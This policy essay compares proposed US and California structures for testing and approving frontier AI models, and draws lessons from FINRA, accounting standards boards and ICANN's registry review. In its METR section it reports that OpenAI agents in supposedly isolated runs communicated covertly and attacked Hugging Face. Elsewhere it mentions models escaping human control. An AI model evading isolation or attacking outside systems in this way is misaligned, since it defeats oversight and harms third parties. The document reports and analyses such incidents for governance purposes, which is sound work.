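As in the original dispute, the accuracy of the counts and the realism of the tools are factual questions, but calling two break-ins in fifty a low risk is a value judgement. SB 813 doesn't separate the two kinds of question or say who should answer either. It also doesn't require the verifiers to exchange data or explain why their results differ.

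The agency could reduce such disagreements over time. It must review its criteria regularly and, where practicable, align them with existing professional standards, and in doing so it could have verifiers use a common test for cyberattacks. That would help with later models, but the developer would already have two reports and could show customers the better one. If a lawsuit followed, each side could rely on a different state-designated verifier, and a judge or jury would have to choose between them.

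### What METR's investigation cost

Investigating a serious incident can be expensive even when the developer cooperates. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated what the agents had done and why. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free for its models, and that it relied on a model from the same family as the agents that took part.

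METR called its work an independent investigation. It is separate from OpenAI, and its published findings were embarrassing for the company. But it depended on OpenAI for expensive credits that it may need again. Nothing in Stan's report suggests that OpenAI made the credits conditional on the result.

SB 813 would probably allow a developer to give a verifier free computing. The law lets verifiers take money from the developers they assess, and it would be odd to permit a $400,000 fee but forbid free computing worth the same amount. However, the text doesn't mention free credits, so the agency will have to decide whether they make a verifier dependent on the developer. The law also doesn't create a fund that verifiers could use to buy their own computing. Anthropic, which supported SB 813, suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators in a June 2026 policy framework.

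The choice of model is a separate problem that more money might not solve. A model may share blind spots with related models and so overlook some of the behaviour it is supposed to find. A verifier could have people check a sample of the model's work, or give the same records to another company's model and compare the results. But people can't read everything that 1,200 agents wrote, and developers may not want a rival's model to process their confidential records.

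### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Developers that choose and pay their own verifiers can shop for a lenient one, much as banks shopped for credit ratings before 2008. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* answers that a lax verifier can lose its licence. If companies A and B both use the same lax verifier and B's model causes a disaster, the government can revoke the verifier's licence, and A loses its legal protection along with B. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier they know is lax.

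The strength of this threat depends on how much the companies would lose. For example, suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $4 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $200 million in expected claims. A developer that cared only about money would avoid that verifier if it thought the yearly chance of revocation was above 2%. In California, the developer has no legal protection to lose. If revocation would cost it only $10 million, through bad publicity and repeat testing, it would use the verifier even if it thought the yearly chance was as high as 40%.

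The threat of revocation in Ball's proposal has weaknesses even where the protection exists. Officials may hesitate to punish company A for company B's disaster, especially if most of the industry uses the same regulator. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the government to save it for serious misconduct, but companies have less to fear from a punishment they expect to be rare. Company A also can't easily see how strictly the regulator treats company B. If officials notice the regulator's leniency only after a disaster, revocation may come too late to prevent the danger that matters most.

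California's law leaves out two safeguards from its early versions. Designations would have expired after three years, requiring verifiers to reapply. The state could also have revoked a designation if a model the verifier had approved caused serious harm. Under the final law, such harm is not in itself a ground for revocation, though it might lead the agency to question the verifier's competence.

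Revocation also doesn't stop a developer from hiring several honest verifiers and publishing only the most favourable report. Suppose each verifier has a 30% chance of judging a borderline model safe. If the developer hires three, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. No verifier has been lenient, so the agency would have no reason to revoke a designation.

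The agency could make this harder when it writes its criteria. The law lists what the agency must consider "at a minimum", which seems to leave room for more. The agency could require verifiers to register each assessment before they start and to publish a summary of the result, whatever it is. Customers and courts would then know about the two unfavourable reports. But if developers disliked the rule enough, they could turn to evaluators the state hadn't designated, which the law allows.

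## Proposals for a United States frontier AI standards body

Developers in California do not have to use the verifiers that the state designates. In 2026 company leaders, Treasury officials and members of Congress proposed national plans that would be harder to avoid, because most would let someone keep an unsafe model off the American market. The plans differ mainly in who would have that power. By early December Congress had passed none of them, and the only new national arrangement in operation was a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies.

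### Blocking models without a procedure

The federal government had already restricted some frontier models that summer. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk. Companies could decline, but in the same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. It restored them gradually after negotiating with the administration. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

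Both companies called these measures excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Whether a restriction is excessive is a question of both fact and policy. Officials alone decided what the evidence showed, how much risk was acceptable and what the companies had to do. If the order rested on the main export control statute, Anthropic also had little prospect of an appeal, because Congress exempted decisions under that law from the ordinary court review of agency action. Senate Democrats complained of a "black-box" process and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models. Each of the plans that followed offers companies a more predictable process.

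### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposes a standards body with federal oversight and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the body's funding, because it would need expensive computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

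The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". It would then test those models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that involved national security. Developers would advise on the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

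At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. "Up to" sets no minimum, so a company could submit a model the day before. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

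The standards body would therefore answer both kinds of question. In the invented dispute at the start, it could count the break-ins, which is a factual matter. But to say whether nine in fifty is a pass, it would also have to choose a pass mark. Hassabis's plan has no appeal route and does not give that choice to an elected official, though the federal overseer might claim it. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide this.

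It also leaves open who decides that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. Testing stays voluntary by default, so a developer that prefers this can delay the change by continuing to find faults in the tests. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. A fixed date would meet his objection better than a condition that nobody is assigned to judge.

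Hassabis's proposal won praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had generally opposed regulating AI, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under that plan, an independent regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would jointly set the safety standards.

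Giving banks a say might help a little, since they are likely targets of AI-assisted attacks and so have reason to want strict tests. It would not address concerns about biological weapons. Officials had not decided what the tests would be, who would pay for them or how far the SEC's role would extend. In July the plan was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. The commitments the administration has published since then fall under its voluntary accord, not a new regulator.

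### How FINRA settles disputes

Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work. Members also elect some of its governors, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

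Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA must submit each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and the whole process can take up to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved, so the SEC cannot block a rule by failing to act. Some routine rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

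A disciplinary case goes through a fixed series of steps:

1. FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm or broker of breaking a rule.
2. A panel hears the evidence. It usually consists of a professional hearing officer, whom FINRA employs, and two people with experience in the industry.
3. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which includes members from inside and outside the industry.
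4. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which examines the facts and the law for itself. It can cancel or reduce a penalty but not increase it.
5. If the firm still objects, it can go to a federal court of appeals.

FINRA's tiered dispute resolution doesn't separate facts from values. The hearing panel decides both what a broker did and how severe the penalty should be, and the SEC can reconsider both decisions. The separation comes earlier, when FINRA writes a rule and the SEC approves it. In an equivalent system for AI, a standards body would propose a pass mark and a government agency would have to accept or reject it by a deadline. Hassabis's plan would be clearer about acceptable risk if it included that step.

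The courts may also limit what such a body could do without government review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The judges worried that expulsion would put the firm out of business before that review. Blocking one model is less drastic than closing a company, so the reasoning may not apply. If it did, a private AI body could fail a model, but the ban might have to wait for a government review.

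FINRA's critics think it is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who says it favours brokerages over investors, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". According to SLCG Economic Consulting, it labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG's analysis of public records found at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but that interest does not easily explain why FINRA labelled no firms at all.

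An AI version would have far fewer members. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and losing one could force the body to lay off staff. Compulsory fees set by law would remove most of that threat, but they would do less to fix the shortage of experts, many of whom would be former or future employees of the companies they were testing.

### Judges in the Senate draft

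Three senators have discussed a bill with a more explicit route of appeal. John Thune leads the Republican majority, Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar is the senior Democrat in the talks. They hadn't published a text when the talks stalled in September, but *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill's main terms, based on interviews with Senate aides and others.

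Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

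According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators' main unresolved dispute was over who would control the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing.

Cruz seems to care more about who makes the final decision. On 29 September he blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner, which would have set up an AI Safety Board, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz's own negotiations were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election.

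Federal judges serve for life, so they can be independent of both the company and the president. But to decide whether a developer took "reasonable" precautions, a judge in such a case would have to settle both the factual question of what the model could do and the policy question of whether the danger justified the cost of doing more. Courts routinely decide both in negligence cases, but they have less experience with models that change every few months. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert instead of relying on the two sides' witnesses, although judges seldom do. If Congress made such appointments routine, Cruz's judges would have something close to an expert panel.

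The draft also needs a rule for what happens to the model while the case is pending. Rozen mentions both a government power to block and a role for the courts when the government wants to use it, so either side might have to go to court first. If a court took four months to decide, and a new model had twelve months before rivals overtook it, the case would take up a third of the model's useful life.

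- If the block takes effect at once, a developer that deserves to win loses a third of the model's useful life.
- If the government must win in court first, the public is exposed to a dangerous model for four months. If the developer has let people download the model, no later order can get it back.

If the evidence gives an 80% chance that the model is acceptable, as in the earlier example, blocking it first makes sense only if four months with a dangerous model would be more than four times as bad as four months without an acceptable one. A judge could shorten the wait with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends partly on who is likely to win and partly on the public interest. The judge would have less evidence when making that decision.

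Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report from Punchbowl, a political news service, that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. If the report is right, a company that the bill would regulate delayed it over how it would be enforced. Others also had a chance to influence the bill, since AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished draft in September, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

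Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could now take up a bill only in the short session after the election. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Cantwell has released her own framework for catastrophic risks.

### Amodei's plan and the December bills

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted stronger government powers than Hassabis did. In the summer he called for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block models from its first day. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* contrasts this with Hassabis's gradual approach and with Altman's idea of an American-led international forum. Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported objection in the Senate talks, unless the company disliked only the form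 of the blocking power.

Amodei added detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training and releases. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is a value judgement that legislators could make in advance, but someone would still have to decide whether a model is "much stronger" than the last. Sacks, who had liked Hassabis's plan, called this one "regulatory capture".

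*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had proposed by 4 December and that would grant similar powers. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three,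 but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release, so a slow regulator would hurt the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, the type of body that California plans to designate. Two competent verifiers could disagree, as they could in California, but under either bill a government regulator would be available to choose between them.

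A company can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court even if the law that created the agency doesn't mention appeals. The court normally considers whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had, and doesn't redo the tests. An agency under the Amodei plan or the December bills would probably face this kind of review unless Congress chose otherwise. The review would protect a developer against a careless or arbitrary ban, but not against a ban by officials who reasonably preferred more caution.

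### The voluntary accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

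- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- by the same date, try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord.

The White House said that the controls should monitor models' alignment in "critical areas" and ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The second phrase presumably refers to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has fully defined the critical areas, as IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out, so an auditor hired in December may have to start work before knowing what to check.

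Each company will write its own standards and hire its own auditor, so it effectively decides how much risk is acceptable. The auditors have no deadline, and the published commitments do not require a company to delay a model that its auditor considers dangerous. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and his officials can ask difficult questions. The Commerce Department could also issue another order like the one in June, which may give the companies a better reason to comply than anything in the accord.

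| Proposal | Who finds the facts | Who sets acceptable risk | Who can block a release | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Standards body and national laboratories | Standards body, through its pass mark | Nobody at first, then the standards body | Nobody named |
| Treasury plan | Undecided | AI and financial companies, jointly | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Disputed | Congress in general terms, then officials and judges | The government, perhaps through a court | Federal courts |
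| Amodei | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Federal agency | Federal agency | Probably federal courts |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government | Commerce secretary | Probably federal courts |
| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations | Government, through licences | Government | Probably federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Verification organisations | No binding federal standard | Government | Probably federal courts |
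| White House accord | Auditors that companies hire | Each company | Nobody under the accord | Nobody |

### Money, secrecy and weak measurements

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, all current or former specialists in AI policy and security, responded in detail to the idea of an AI version of FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they accept that such a body could be reasonable but argue that its success depends on details that Hassabis and the Treasury left open.

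Like Kalkar and colleagues, they compare industry funding to the credit rating market before 2008. A majority of outside governors offers some protection, but those governors can acquire new interests after they join the board. To address this, they propose that only neutral funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use.

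This arrangement is better than a single industry-funded budget because the companies that have to meet the pass mark would not pay the salaries of the people who set it. Setting the pass mark would still be a policy decision, since a foundation with no financial interest in AI can be more or less cautious than the public. The specifications would therefore need approval from somebody with a public mandate, as FINRA's rules do.

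Secrecy is a harder problem. An AI body would quickly produce findings that were themselves national security assets, which FINRA's inspectors have never done. It would also have early access to every leading developer's models, making it an obvious target for spies. If security agencies took control to protect that information, outsiders could no longer check the body's work, but if the body avoided sensitive tests, an adversary might discover a dangerous ability first. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that American allies would accept a body funded by American companies.

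A secret finding can still go through a fair appeal, because the developer already knows its own model and a judge can examine classified evidence in private. Civil society groups and smaller developers would have to trust the result without seeing the evidence. Even if the government kept the test secret, it could publish the pass mark and the outcome so that the public could at least debate the level of risk.

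Finally, nobody has settled how to measure frontier models. Models outgrow benchmarks, test results often come without any statement of uncertainty, and a certificate describes a model at one moment, although its developer may change it later. The Council on Foreign Relations piece treats this as a design problem rather than a reason for delay. Hassabis suggests updating the tests, perhaps every quarter. Frequent updates would keep the tests relevant, but a developer could reasonably complain if the pass mark changed between a model's training and its release. It would also be difficult to compare models tested in different quarters.

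### Who should write the standards

A coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals objected to letting companies set the rules at all. In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), the coalition asked Senate leaders to empower the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. It also called for compulsory independent audits and asked Congress to let states keep stronger laws. The signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

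The letter comes closer than most of the proposals to having independent experts settle factual questions and a public authority settle questions of value. The signatories cited incidents in which models escaped human control, and developers' incomplete disclosures about those incidents. They did not explain how the government would find enough experts to write good standards, or who would decide when an auditor and a developer disagreed. Companies would reply that they know their models best, which is a good reason to consult them about the tests but not to let them set the limit.

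Some critics fear that government standards would favour the largest developers. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers might struggle. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. This would protect most small companies, but one that built a model powerful enough to compete with the largest developers would lose the exemption for that model.

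### Regulators who answer to the president

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis argues that an independent federal regulator is no longer possible. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which began when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. By law, presidents had been able to remove the commission's members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The president could fire the official in charge of an AI regulator whether Congress put it in a new department, the Commerce Department or the Treasury.

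Presidential control is less of a problem for value questions than for factual ones. There is a democratic case for letting someone who answers to voters decide whether a one-in-ten chance of a serious cyberattack is acceptable. But a president who can dismiss the head of a testing agency can punish an unwelcome finding or discourage officials from making one. The SAFE AI Act carries this risk because government evaluators would do the testing and a cabinet secretary would act on the results. MONITOR and FRONTIER would keep the testers outside the government, though the regulator might still control which testers could work.

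Gadinis puts the Treasury plan in the same category and says the new body would report to a Treasury official. Bloomberg's sources said it would report to the SEC. Either way, the president could dismiss the overseer. The staff of a private body like FINRA would have more protection because they would not be federal officials. A president who disliked their findings would have to persuade the SEC to overturn them, which would take longer and leave a public record.

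### The accounting alternative

Gadinis would rather build on what companies already do. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive AI use since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He thinks what is missing is a written standard and independent auditors to check that each developer follows it. He distrusts structures that no outsider inspects, citing OpenAI's non-profit board, which failed as a check on its chief executive. The board committees in the White House accord could fail in the same way.

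His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it worked like a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments "and nothing else". More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States has its own board with a similar design.

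The veto is even more indirect than Gadinis suggests, because the authorities approve the foundation's trustees, who then appoint the people who write the standards. For AI, this structure would let governments keep industry insiders off the board without letting a president rewrite a test or fire the person who ran it. A developer could not overrule the board by lobbying one official. Auditors would check each company against the published standard, much as they check its accounts.

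The board would still be making value judgements. Accounting standards mainly cover how companies describe their finances, and investors then decide what to do with the information. If an AI standard defined when a model was too dangerous to release, the board would be making that decision for everyone. A standard that covered only how developers test and report would suit an independent board much better, but a government would still have to set and enforce the limit for release. Accounting boards also depend on governments for enforcement. National laws and regulators require companies to follow the boards' standards, and the SEC can refuse accounts that don't comply.

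Governments have influenced the boards' decisions without having a formal veto. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the international board relaxed a rule on how banks value their assets after pressure from the European Union, and skipped its usual consultation. In April 2009, the American board eased its own valuation rules three weeks after a congressional hearing at which members threatened to step in. The EU could have refused to adopt the international board's rule, and Congress could have overridden the American board by law. An AI standards board would be open to the same pressure whenever a government badly wanted a model released.

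## Technical and policy disputes over internet domain names

Unlike the accounting boards, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) enforces its own rules, through contracts. It is a private non-profit company in California that coordinates the internet's domain names. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments take part in its work, and the US government gave up its last formal oversight of it in 2016. ICANN's procedure for technical disputes settled its first hard case in three months. Governments raise objections through a separate process, and a dispute over one name, .amazon, lasted more than five years.

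A top-level domain is the last part of an internet address, such as .com. For each one, ICANN has a contract with a registry operator, the company that keeps the master list of names with that ending. Nobody else can run the list, so a change to how it works affects everyone who uses those addresses. In 2003 Verisign, which runs .com and .net, began with little warning to send people who mistyped an address to its own search page. The change disrupted other people's software. Verisign suspended the service under pressure from ICANN, but the episode showed that ICANN needed a regular way to judge such changes.

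### How ICANN sorts new services

A registry operator must ask ICANN before it launches a service that could affect other people. In 2005, the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domains, agreed on the *Procedure for use by ICANN in considering requests for consent*, which sets a deadline for each decision-maker.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
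|---|---|---|
| Sorting | ICANN's staff | 15 days |
| Technical review | Up to five members of a standing panel of 20 experts | 45 days |
| Decision after a technical review | ICANN's board of directors | 30 days |
| Competition review | A government competition authority | 45 days |

If the staff find no significant problem, the operator can launch the service. Otherwise, they must refer the request within two business days after the 15 days end. Questions about security or stability go to the panel, and questions about competition go to a government authority. A request that raises both kinds of question can go to both bodies. A technical dispute should therefore end in about three months.

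The two routes have opposite defaults when the reviewer is slow. The operator can launch 45 days after a referral to a competition authority even if the authority hasn't replied, although the authority keeps its ordinary powers under competition law. An operator whose request goes to the panel has to wait for the board. The GNSO did not specify what happens if the board misses its 30-day deadline, and ICANN's *Implementation Notes* allow the board to defer a decision while it asks for more information.

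ICANN's staff decide how to sort the issues. The *Registry Services Evaluation Process* gives the competition part to ICANN's general counsel, who considers prices, effects on related markets and whether the service favours some customers. The general counsel also chooses which authority to refer a request to, which would probably be the European Commission for a European registry with mostly European customers. During the drafting, non-commercial users warned that some issues would be "too important to leave to ICANN staff". Bruce Tonkin of Melbourne IT, a registrar that sells domain names to the public, suggested a standing panel on competition to advise the staff, but the final procedure doesn't include one.

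Sorting disputes by subject does not fully separate facts from values. A competition authority, for example, decides both how a service would affect a market and whether the law should tolerate it. Some objections also fit neither route. In 2015 the registry XYZ.COM proposed a "Chinese Gateway", and three people wrote to ICANN with concerns about government censorship. XYZ.COM withdrew the request, but ICANN has since approved many services that check who is registering a name, as local laws require. If such a service is technically sound and does not harm competition, the procedure assigns nobody to decide whether ICANN should allow it.

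### The .travel proposal

The first request to reach the technical panel resembled the Verisign service that had caused the trouble in 2003. On 23 August 2006, Tralliance Corporation (2006), which ran .travel, asked to add a "wildcard" to its list, an entry that answers for every unregistered name. Normally, if someone types "Duetchland.travel" by mistake, the domain name system replies that the name doesn't exist. The wildcard would instead have replied with the address of Tralliance's search page, which would have offered the name for sale and ranked .travel sites above others.

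ICANN (2006) consulted its standing committee on security before deciding where to send the request, and referred it to the panel on 18 September. The panel's chair had to be acceptable to both ICANN and the registries. For each case, the chair picks reviewers who have no existing competitive, financial or legal conflict of interest. The five reviewers for .travel came from Cisco, three smaller internet companies and a consultancy. One of them, Paul Mockapetris, had designed the domain name system in the 1980s. The reviewers held ten conference calls among themselves and one with Tralliance, read 14 public comments, and reported on 2 November, 45 days after the referral.

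The reviewers concluded that the wildcard would create "a reasonable risk of a meaningful adverse effect" on security and stability. ICANN's *Report on Internet Security and Stability Implications of the Tralliance Corporation search.travel* (2006) explains why. Much software other than web browsers relies on being told when a domain name doesn't exist. With the wildcard, email to a mistyped address might not bounce for days, because the sender's server would keep trying to deliver it. Spam filters would lose a way to detect forged addresses. The reviewers accepted that this would "not destroy the Internet", but they thought the burden would often fall on users and their internet providers rather than on Tralliance or its customers.

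ICANN's board refused the request on 22 November, 91 days after Tralliance submitted it. ICANN's *Review of .TRAVEL Wildcard Proposal* (2006) records a unanimous vote of the 11 directors present. The board voted before the public had finished commenting on the panel's report.

The reviewers had to answer a question that was partly technical and partly about policy. The GNSO had defined security and stability in some detail. A service affects stability, for instance, if it breaks recognised technical standards or makes internet servers respond more slowly or less consistently. But the GNSO had not defined a "reasonable" risk or a "meaningful" effect. Engineers can establish that email would be delayed, but somebody has to judge whether delayed email from a small domain matters enough to block a new service.

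The reviewers also considered questions that look more like policy. They argued that browsers could offer the same help with mistyped names without the side effects, and that approving the wildcard might oblige ICANN to let larger domains have one too. They were probably right on both points, but comparing benefits and considering precedent go beyond measuring a risk.

The five engineers described their report as a technical evaluation, not as advice to approve or refuse the wildcard. This distinction made little practical difference because, under the GNSO's rules, an operator may not offer a service if the board finds the same "reasonable risk" that the engineers found. The rules do not require the board to weigh that risk against the benefits, so the directors could have approved the wildcard only by rejecting the engineers' technical finding.

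In effect, the GNSO had already made the main value judgement by deciding that a reasonable risk of meaningful harm was enough to block a service. ICANN's committee for ordinary internet users had wanted a rule more favourable to operators, which would have required anyone seeking to forbid a service to prove public harm. The reviewers said nobody could anticipate every side effect of a wildcard without testing practically every application on the internet, and under the GNSO's rule that uncertainty counted against Tralliance.

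The case also shows how an argument can reach the wrong decision-maker. ICANN's staff had found no significant competition issue, so no competition authority heard the case. The reviewers then argued that a registry's wildcard would harm competition by stopping browser makers and internet providers from offering their own help with mistyped names. The objection was serious, but the reviewers who brought it to the board were engineers whose remit excluded competition. The objection probably didn't affect the result, because the technical objections were enough for a refusal. In a closer case, the directors might have relied on an economic argument that no specialist had examined.

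### How often ICANN has used the panel

The panel's second case had the opposite outcome. A registry wanted to release some two-character names under .name, which raised concern about names that matched existing top-level domains, such as "uk.name". *Result of ICANN study of &lt;tld&gt;.&lt;tld&gt;* (Davies, 2006) quotes the panel's conclusion that this did not create a reasonable risk, and ICANN approved the request.

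Referrals have been rare since then. ICANN's *Summary Analysis of RSEP Requests* (2016) counts four referrals among the 238 requests ICANN had published by March 2016. The board approved three of the four. The panel seems to have received no referrals in 2017, since the *Summary Analysis of RSEP Requests* (2018) mentions no new ones. Search.travel is still the only request marked "Not Approved" in *RSEP Process*, ICANN's list of requests to early 2021. The 2016 count has no category for referrals to competition authorities, so ICANN had apparently made few or none.

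The panel can be useful even though only one request has been refused in about 15 years. Most requests are routine, such as adding another alphabet or a lock that prevents accidental changes to a name. After the .travel case, every other registry knew that a wildcard would be refused. Operators can also discuss a request with ICANN before submitting it and withdraw it if the reaction is bad, as Verisign did with several. But there have been too few cases to know how well the procedure would work if the five reviewers disagreed, or if the board wanted to overrule them.

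ICANN has kept the procedure. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026) still requires registries to use it for any service their contract doesn't already cover.

### What governments can do

Governments take part in ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee. The committee cannot give the board orders, but its advice has special weight if the governments adopt it by consensus, meaning that none formally objects. Since 2016 the board has needed a 60% vote to reject such advice. If it does reject the advice, ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) requires the two sides to try in good faith to find a solution both can accept. If they fail, the board can go ahead without the governments' agreement.

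The board has 16 voting directors. ICANN's *Rec 11*, a working paper from the negotiations over the rule, puts the old threshold for rejecting the governments' advice at nine votes, a simple majority. The new threshold of 60 percent requires ten votes, only one more than before, while a proposed two-thirds majority would have required eleven. Seven directors can now prevent the board from rejecting the advice, where it used to take eight.

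The board's habit of following the committee's advice may matter more than formal votes. In a 2015 email exchange, *Does the proposed change to the GAC Bylaw*, Steve DelBianco of the trade association NetChoice wrote that the board almost always tried to follow the advice, and that he knew of no case in which it had voted on whether to accept or reject it. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* attributes the committee's influence to the combined burdens of refusing: a higher threshold, written reasons, negotiations, delay, and the risk that governments will pass national laws to get what they want. It cites .xxx, a domain for pornography that the board approved in 2011, as proof that the board can still refuse.

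People who object to the board's decisions can appeal in two ways. They can ask for reconsideration within 30 days. Under the 2005 rules, a committee of board members handled these requests and heard them only on limited grounds, such as the board's failure to consider important information. Objectors can also ask, as Amazon did, for an independent review, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has followed its own articles and bylaws.

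### The dispute over .amazon

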